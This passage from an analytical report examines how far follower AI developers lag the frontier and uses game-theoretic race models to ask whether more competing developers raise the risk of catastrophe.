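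Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. In the example where the leader's spending triples each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 12.6 months behind. If distillation cuts the follower's costs to a quarter, its budget is equivalent to four tenths of the leader's, and the lag falls to five months.

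### How far behind are they?

Measured lags are about that size, although they vary with who measures them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and seven points.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only in hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z AI's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on the long attack it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the long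 attack weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares models using a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A gap of 200 points means the stronger model has about three times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that the DeepSeek model had an even chance of solving.

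CAISI used a similar method in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The most recent figure, from October, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber only | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, general | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 months |
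| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6–7 months |

The lag in the cyber rows shrinks until July and then grows again, but this may not be a real trend, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. AISI also warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that two closed models had made in April.

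The choice of test explains much of the disagreement over general capability. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders by DeepSeek's own figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some of them were private. Developers can't train for a test they haven't seen, so CAISI's figure is probably closer to the truth. Easy tests also hide differences between models. On advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

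Even a six-month lag is impressive given the difference in resources. Z AI's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of $30 billion a year by March 2026.

A subtler problem is that these measurements show how long ago a leader was at the follower's current level, but a lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model then scored nine points higher, and nobody knew how long Z AI would take to reach that score.

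Moonshot AI's models gained 3.4 points on the Epoch index between late January and late April 2026. At that rate, Moonshot would need about six and a half months to gain eight points, rather than the four months that the usual measure suggests. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, whose scores have wide margins of error. Epoch's interval for the later model, Kimi K2.6, runs from 148 to 159. That range includes Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

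Followers with closed models may be much closer to the leaders than those with open-weight models. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch index in April 2026, two months after Anthropic released a model with almost the same score. A forecaster who applies the lag of open-weight models to every follower will therefore count too few leading developers.

### Turnover at the top

The leaders also overtake each other often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model had led it for even four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

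These changes include cases where a developer replaces its own best model. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between developers since March 2023, or roughly one every three to four months. Leads at the very top are still short by this measure. But frequent changes don't require many competitors, since two companies taking turns could produce the same number.

### Could AI research make leads grow?

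Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the developer with the best model also makes the fastest progress on the next one. This could make a small lead grow, even if old models are cheap to copy, but only if the extra speed lets the leader advance faster than followers can imitate it.

A simple model makes the condition exact. Measure the gap in months of progress at the leader's normal pace, and suppose that three things change it each month:

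- The follower loses d months because it has less compute.
- It recovers a fraction c of the gap by copying.
- It loses a further fraction a of the gap, because the leader has better AI to help with research.

The gap stops changing when the losses equal the recovery, which gives

lead = d ÷ (c − a)

A hypothetical follower would lose 0.8 months of progress every month without copying, but recovers 20 per cent of the gap by copying.

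| Extra loss from the leader's better AI (a) | Lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months |
| 5% of the gap per month | 5.3 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 15% | 16 months |
| 20% or more | Grows without limit |

The lead doubles when a is half of c, long before it starts to grow without limit. a includes only the difference in AI help between the two developers. If both use equally good AI for research, both speed up and neither gains on the other.

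Anthropic's own measurements show that AI does a rapidly growing share of the company's work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Neither figure gives a value for a, because a developer can hand a quarter of its research to AI and still have to wait for the same experiments to finish, and its rivals may also be handing research to AI.

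METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a short commentary on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. The paper analyses when feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. The two METR researchers are least certain about how much a more capable model would speed up algorithmic progress, which is also the main uncertainty about *a*. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as a loose first draft.

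*Generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time quickly approaches zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without this. If the loop includes months of training, followers have those months to copy the previous round.

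The lags measured so far don't show a runaway lead. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, a change small enough to be noise. In April 2026, Epoch described the benefit leaders got from using AI in their own research as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Leaders can also run more copies of their best models than a follower with little compute can, so the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

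### Models that outsiders can't use

A follower can use a leader's best model for its own research, or try to distil it, only if the leader sells access. Withholding access therefore raises a and lowers c. If a rises from 5 to 10 per cent and c falls from 20 to 15 per cent, the lead in the simple model triples, from 5.3 months to 16.

Partial restrictions can have a similar effect on particular skills. Moonshot AI was within three points of the top of the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. But *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, found that the company's newest model was well below the latest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. Leading American models often refuse to help with hacking, so a follower may not be able to collect the answers it needs to copy that skill. This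 is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a lack of compute for training on long tasks.

Withheld models also distort the measurements. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, which are hard to get for a model that outsiders can't run. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, is in Epoch's May 2026 data as an unreleased system without a score. If a leader withholds each new model for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of four months is really seven. If both withhold their models for the same length of time, the measured lag is correct. Outsiders usually can't tell which is happening, and this also makes it harder for rivals to trust an agreement to slow down.

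A developer that withholds its best model to stay ahead gives up revenue it needs to pay for the next one, and it may lose customers to a rival whose public model is better. Selling access to only a few customers brings in some of that revenue and gives followers fewer chances to copy the model than a public release would. A developer is therefore most likely to keep a long lead by withholding models if investors, a parent company or a government will pay its costs.

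## Does an extra competitor make everyone less careful?

When a follower catches up, each leading developer has one more rival that could beat it to the next advance. This could make every developer less careful. The best-known model of an AI race mostly supports this idea, but under some conditions an extra team makes disaster less likely.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

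The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the level of *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a rival's safe win is as good for a team as its own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

A team that gives up all its precautions adds one point to its score. If μ is 1, that point is enough to beat almost any rival. If μ is 5, teams differ much more in capability, and giving up precautions makes up for only a small part of the difference.

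Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the team gains εes/μ.
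- If it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

when μ is less than en. Otherwise every team chooses full safety.

In this version of the model, the number of teams affects only the loss a team expects from cutting corners, not the gain. An extra rival reduces that expected loss because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions.

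With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five choose s = 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams choose full safety and five choose s = 0.4, so the risk rises from zero to 60 per cent. (The formulas are for two or more teams. A single team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to take any risk.)

### What the teams know about each other

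Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less reason to cut corners. In equilibrium a team chooses

s = x/T, where T = e(n − 1) + 1

and teams with a capability of T or more choose full safety. Since the most capable team always wins, the overall risk of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)T) if μ is less than T, and Tⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

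If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Call it Δ. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It would get s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by losing, so it stops trying when these are equal, at s = Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e. For example, with e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the risk is 70 per cent. Averaged over all possible gaps, it is

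1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e, and 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

More teams make a close second more likely. The average gap is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five.

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | Teams | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
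| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five usually raises the risk of disaster, but it cuts the risk by more than half when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. They also find, to their surprise, that the race is never safer when teams know more about capabilities than when they know nothing about them.

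### When more teams make the race safer

This exception is easy to miss because the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), mentions only that extra teams can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that the exception arises because only weak teams take risks when information is private, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

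The last two rows of the table show how this works. With two teams, T is 1.5, so a team takes risks only if its capability is in the bottom 30 per cent of the range. The stronger team wins, so a risk-taker wins only if both teams are that weak. The probability of that is 0.3², or 9 per cent. The average risk in those cases is one third, so the overall risk is 3.0 per cent.

With five teams, T rises to 3, and a team takes risks if it is in the bottom 60 per cent. Each team is therefore less careful than before. But a risk-taker wins only if all five teams are below that level, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent. The best of five weak teams is also likely to be close to the level at which it would choose full safety, so the average risk in those cases is only one sixth, and the overall risk is 1.3 per cent.

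The benefit doesn't continue as more teams join.

| Teams (e = 0.5, μ = 5, private information) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 17% |

With ten teams, T is higher than the greatest possible capability, so even the strongest team cuts corners. The exception supports having three to six teams instead of two under these conditions, but not having as many as possible.

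The fall in risk also depends on rivals not knowing each other's capability. If they do know, and enmity and the range of capabilities stay the same, the risk rises from 9.7 to 22 per cent instead. AI developers are somewhere between these two cases, because they can test each other's released models but not the ones their rivals are holding back.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

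### A race with many rounds

The teams in that model each make one choice and never see the result of anyone else's. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a race of W rounds using *evolutionary game theory*, in which teams tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most rather than calculate the best one.

One strategy is always safe and another is always unsafe. The third, *conditionally safe*, starts safe and stays safe only as long as every team in the group was safe in the previous round.

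Safe development costs c per round and has a speed of 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and has a higher speed, v. In each round the teams share a benefit b from the market in proportion to their speeds. If k of the n teams are safe, the payoffs for the round are

- b/(k + v(n − k)) − c for a safe team
- vb/(k + v(n − k)) for an unsafe team

With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6. The first team to finish also wins a large prize, B, and teams that finish together share it. An unsafe team may lose everything in a setback, with probability p if it is always unsafe. In each round, others may also find out that it is being unsafe, and then it earns nothing for that round.

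In a short race the prize is worth far more than the payoffs from the rounds. A safe team gets part of it only if all n teams are safe, and its share is then 1/n. An unsafe team gets a share in any group: all of the prize if no other team is unsafe, half if one other is, and so on. Over all the possible groups, these shares add up to

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The unsafe team also finishes v times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore more likely to spread than unsafe development if 1/n is greater than (1 − p)vH, or

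p > 1 − 1/(nvH)

| Teams (v = 1.5) | Setback risk needed for safety to spread |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 8 | 97% |

As a group, the teams are better off being safe when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33 per cent for any number of teams. Between the two thresholds, all the teams become unsafe even though they would earn more if they were all safe. This range is 33 to 78 per cent with two teams and 33 to 94 per cent with five.

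The number of competitors matters only when the risk of a setback is very high. At a risk of 85 per cent, teams would tend to act safely if there were two of them but not if there were five. At 60 per cent, they would tend to act unsafely in either case, so removing three of the five teams would not change how the others behave.

For the lower threshold, "better off" refers only to the teams' own earnings. In the model, unsafe development is therefore better when the chance of a setback is 30 per cent. Han and colleagues also study setbacks that harm the other teams, but the payoffs still leave out effects on the public.

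### The length of the race and the chance of being found out

The length of a race can matter more than the number of teams. In simulations with a 60 per cent setback risk and a prize of 10,000, Han and colleagues find that unsafe development dominates a short two-team race. The two safer strategies take over when the race is long enough, because the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. A conditionally safe team also loses little by being careful in the first round, since it has many more rounds in which to respond.

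If unsafe teams are never found out, conditional safety spreads in a very long race once the setback risk is above c/b. With b = 6 and c = 1, this threshold is 17 per cent for any number of teams. If an unsafe team has a 50 per cent chance of being found out each round, the threshold in the two-team race falls to 6 per cent. In a short race, being found out makes almost no difference, because the unsafe team loses one round's income and can still win the prize.

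The finding that group size doesn't matter in a long race is weaker than it looks, because the payoffs apply the setback risk to teams that are always unsafe but not to a conditionally safe team that has switched to unsafe development. If that team faced the same risk, the threshold would be nc/b, which is 33 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Part of this difference comes from the assumption that the market doesn't grow when more teams enter, so each extra team leaves less income for the others while the cost of safety stays the same.

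Every team in these groups also competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the two-team race on networks, where each team competes only with its neighbours. Unsafe development became much less common when a few teams had many connections and most had few, but arranging teams in a regular grid made almost no difference. The populations had at least 100 teams, so it's unclear whether the result applies to six developers.

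Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the race in groups of three to five. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but made mistakes in tracking the state of the game or calculating payoffs. The results, which Pham and colleagues call exploratory, are a poor guide to what companies would do.

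### If the best team doesn't always win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, assume that a higher score only improves a team's odds of winning. A number m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is close to zero, the result is mostly luck, so teams gain almost nothing by cutting corners and choose full safety. When m is very large, the team with the highest score almost always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

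Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only two competitors, but it is simple to apply their rule to n equally capable teams. In equilibrium

s = n/((n − 1)em)

or full safety if this is more than 1. With e = 1 and m = 4, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 62.5 per cent for three and 69 per cent for five. It never goes above 75 per cent, however many teams join. In the original no-information model with e = 1 and μ = 1, it approaches 100 per cent. An extra competitor still makes everyone less careful, but the first few have most of the effect.

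The warning about public information depends more heavily on the assumption that the leading team is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead is enough to win. Otherwise it is safer, because teams that discover a large gap between them compete less.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each team has less reason to take precautions. When there is no information, e = 1, μ = 1 and the team with the highest score always wins, this change raises the risk of disaster with two teams from 50 to 75 per cent.

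The winner could also share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If developers value the donations as much as their own profits, giving away a share τ reduces enmity from e to e(1 − τ). In the no-information case with e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams would each have to pledge half the prize to make full safety the equilibrium, and five would each have to pledge four fifths. Sharing can therefore cancel the effect of extra competitors, but the share required rises with their number.

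### If teams can watch and respond

Real developers can change course when they see what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, at the risk of a disaster that would affect both. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of capability. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. A firm that stops at that level knows the others will see it and stop in turn, until only one is left, which also prefers to stop.

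Transparency makes stopping possible in this model, so the claim that teams are safer when they know less about each other doesn't hold here. If teams learn too slowly that another has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium. The effect of an extra competitor therefore depends partly on whether the others can monitor it.

Repeated races can also have more than one equilibrium. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-player version of the Han race in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Both players being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria if the maximum setback risk is between about 52 and 92 per cent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that racing and slowing down can both be equilibria at intermediate levels of danger. In such cases a forecaster needs to know what the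 developers expect of each other, because the number of developers doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

The two-player experiment also linked unsafe choices to falling behind, though Pham and colleagues, who use the same game, note that this link came from exploratory analysis. If the link holds for companies, a newcomer that overtakes an established developer could cause more risk-taking than one that enters behind the others.

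### If safety doesn't slow developers down

In the Armstrong model, every unit of safety costs a unit of score. Suppose instead that it costs θ units. In the no-information case, the equilibrium becomes

s = μ/(θen)

With e = 1 and μ = 1, each of five teams chooses s = 0.2 if θ is 1, but full safety if θ is 0.2 or less. If safety doesn't slow teams down, every team chooses full safety, no matter how many rivals it has.

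Some safety work may help a developer compete. Customers might prefer a model that follows instructions more reliably, for example. But holding back a finished model for an extra month of testing gives rivals time to get ahead. Extra competitors should therefore put more pressure on testing time than on safety work that also improves the product. A forecast of total safety spending might not show this, since spending could rise while testing periods get shorter.

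### If capability depends on the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability from the same range, however many teams there are. But real developers compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers, so more teams would probably leave each with less. If the range of capabilities shrinks in proportion, going from two teams to five reduces μ from 1 to 0.4. With no information and e = 1, the risk then rises from 50 to 92 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the range stays the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

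Mergers create a problem for the opposite conclusion, that fewer teams are safer. Suppose capabilities are public, e is 1, and three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

| Change | Gap between the best two | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| The third team closes | 0.4 | 60% |
| The second team closes | 0.5 | 50% |
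| The second and third merge and reach 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

In each of the last three rows the number of teams falls from three to two, but the risk stays the same in one row, falls in another and rises in the third. The merger is the most dangerous change because it gives the leader a closer rival. If the leader had bought the second team instead, the gap would have been at least 0.5 and the risk no more than 50 per cent. A forecaster should therefore estimate how close a merged AI developer will be to its nearest rival before predicting whether a merger between leading developers will make the race safer.

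## Does the answer hold when compute, speed and shared risk are modelled?

In the 2013 race model, luck determines each team's capability, and the team chooses only how much safety to give up. Real developers also decide how to use their computing power and how fast to go, and a disaster at one could harm the others. Three working papers from 2026 add these features. Two find that more developers usually means more danger, and the third finds that competition can make firms release a system too early or too late.

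### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

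The result about the number of firms assumes that the whole industry shares a fixed pool of resources. If the pool is 600 units, three firms would have 200 each and six would have 100 each. Six firms together put more of the pool into speed than three do, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

New firms may bring their own resources rather than split the existing pool. If three newcomers arrive with 200 units each, the industry's total rises to 1,200 units, and each existing firm has as much as before. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to assume a fixed total for the industry or fixed resources for each developer. A fixed total is more plausible in the short run, because chips are scarce. Over several years, fixed resources per developer become more plausible, because new investors can pay for new factories and data centres.

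Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider what happens when every firm has more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on a *critical market size*, which appears to be a number of firms. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below that size, but above it achieving AGI has negative expected value and firms still race.

Dziuda explains why in an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. As an example that is not from the paper, suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and any firm that builds AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

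| What happens | Expected value for one of two firms |
|---|---|
| Neither firm builds AGI | 0 |
| Both race, with equal chances of winning | −50 |
| This firm drops out and its rival carries on | −80 |

Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if its rival is going to carry on, it loses less by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that even a much worse catastrophe would not deter anyone. Every player bears the cost of a catastrophe, so that cost cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In the example, raising the cost from 200 to 2,000 makes racing and dropping out worse by the same amount, and racing is still better by 30. This depends on the firm believing that the risk is 40 per cent whoever wins. A firm that thought its rival was more careful than itself would have a reason to drop out.

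Extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because developers can put more into safety as well as capability, but they raise it when there are more firms than a critical number. This risk is *conditional*, meaning the chance of catastrophe if someone achieves AGI. Suppose that extra resources cut the conditional risk from 20 to 18 per cent but raise the chance of AGI by a given date from 50 to 70 per cent. The overall risk of catastrophe by that date then rises from 10 to 12.6 per cent.

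In this model, a public project that put safety first could make private firms more cautious, even though it would add a competitor, according to UChicago Harris. A subsidy could help if policymakers also limited the number of firms. The critical number presumably depends on the size of the prize and the danger, so a forecaster can't use the model alone to determine whether five leading developers are too many.

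### When is a month's delay worth it?

The economist Li Gan describes the race between speed and safety in that paper as static, meaning that firms choose only once (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead models danger and safety knowledge month by month over a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

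Developers split their compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 per cent. Each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research, and customers get the rest. If capability research gets 50 per cent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

The danger at any time is a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. It is a *shared hazard* because a catastrophe harms every developer, whoever causes it. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 0.1 means a probability of about 10 per cent, and an H of 1.39 means 75 per cent.

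A slower developer has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. V is the net reduction in H from one more month of delay. Delay is useful only if safety research progresses quickly enough. If it made no progress, V would be negative in Gan's calibration, and no developer would have a reason to slow down.

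Now suppose that N identical developers are moving at the same speed, and one considers arriving slightly later. Its decision depends on these quantities:

- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of value lost by waiting a month.
- Π is the prize for winning the commercial contest.
- B is what each developer keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe.
- π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
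- κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.

Each month of waiting reduces the developer's expected payoff in two ways. Discounting reduces it by a fraction r. The developer's chance of winning also falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this fall by Π and dividing by the developer's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a fractional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N.

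The benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Each developer contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so a delay by one of them cuts the total by only V/N per month. The developer accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A *common rule* is a limit on development that binds every leading developer. Under such a rule they all delay, which cuts H by the full V, and none of them falls behind in the contest, so the condition becomes V ≥ r.

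Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at 3B. With three developers, π is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A racing developer would therefore refuse a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.08, while developers under a common rule would accept one that cut it by 0.003.

| | Required cut in cumulative hazard | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
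|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth developer makes no further difference to the probability, because four already put all the compute they can into capability research.

The probability falls to the 6 per cent in the last row only with more than four extra years and an almost complete halt to capability research. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability is 47 per cent, only slightly below the figure for two racing developers.

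### What drives the numbers?

Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their compute into research. The middle row is therefore an assumption, and the results are the changes from it when a developer leaves or joins. All the inputs are illustrative.

Changing κ, which sets how much early arrival matters, has as much effect as changing the number of developers. If early arrival matters half as much, three developers take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent, slightly lower than for two developers with the original κ. If it matters twice as much, three developers race as hard as four do with the original κ. Three developers could therefore be safer in a market where customers readily switch to a better model that arrives later than two developers in a market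 with strong customer loyalty.

Developers behave differently when racing than under a common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only its own part of the hazard. Gan removes these two forces one at a time to measure the effect of each. The measured effects depend on which force is removed first, because the forces multiply each other.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
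| Probability of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Required cut in cumulative hazard when racing | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Contest's part of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, competition for the commercial prize matters more than the uncounted hazard in the 75 per cent case, but less in the 25 per cent case. A forecaster who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should therefore give that prize less weight when explaining why developers hurry.

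The 25 per cent is an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have medians of only 5 to 10 per cent. If the probability at full speed is 10 per cent, a month's delay at a research share of 50 per cent cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.63 per cent. Without any prize, three developers need a cut of 0.75 per cent and two need 0.5 per cent, so three would choose a research share above 50 per cent and two would choose one below it. The number of developers therefore affects their choice even when there is no prize to compete for.

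Each developer in Gan's model keeps its own compute when others join, so the model can't show what happens when developers compete for scarce chips. It also leaves out income from customers, so it understates the cost of a 95 per cent research share. And because each developer picks one research share for the whole period, it can't respond to its rivals' behaviour. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms change speed at any time, while the safe level of capability rises steadily. Two equally capable firms both pause if they are a little above the safe level, but both race if they are far above it.

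Gan also considers developers that publish every capability finding immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research moves all the others forward too. A developer that does more research brings everyone's arrival closer and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so it weighs the two as a common rule would. The condition becomes V = r for any number of developers. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some research private, so some of the competition would return. Even so, an extra developer should matter less in an industry that shares its methods than in one that keeps them secret.

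### If only one developer slows down

*Unilateral restraint* means that one developer slows down while its rivals can still choose their own speed. In Gan's example, one of three developers cuts its research share from 50 per cent to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would require. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

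Milder restraint does only slightly better by this measure. If one developer cuts its share to 10 per cent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 per cent and the probability falls to 68 per cent. Holding all three to 10 per cent would lower the probability to 52 per cent, so one developer's cut achieves 30 per cent of that reduction.

Gan finds that when one of several developers that are level with each other slows down slightly, the others slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is less.

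| Developers | Prize needed for rivals to follow a small slowdown |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any prize |
| 3 | More than 3B |
| 4 | More than 8B |
| 5 | More than 15B |

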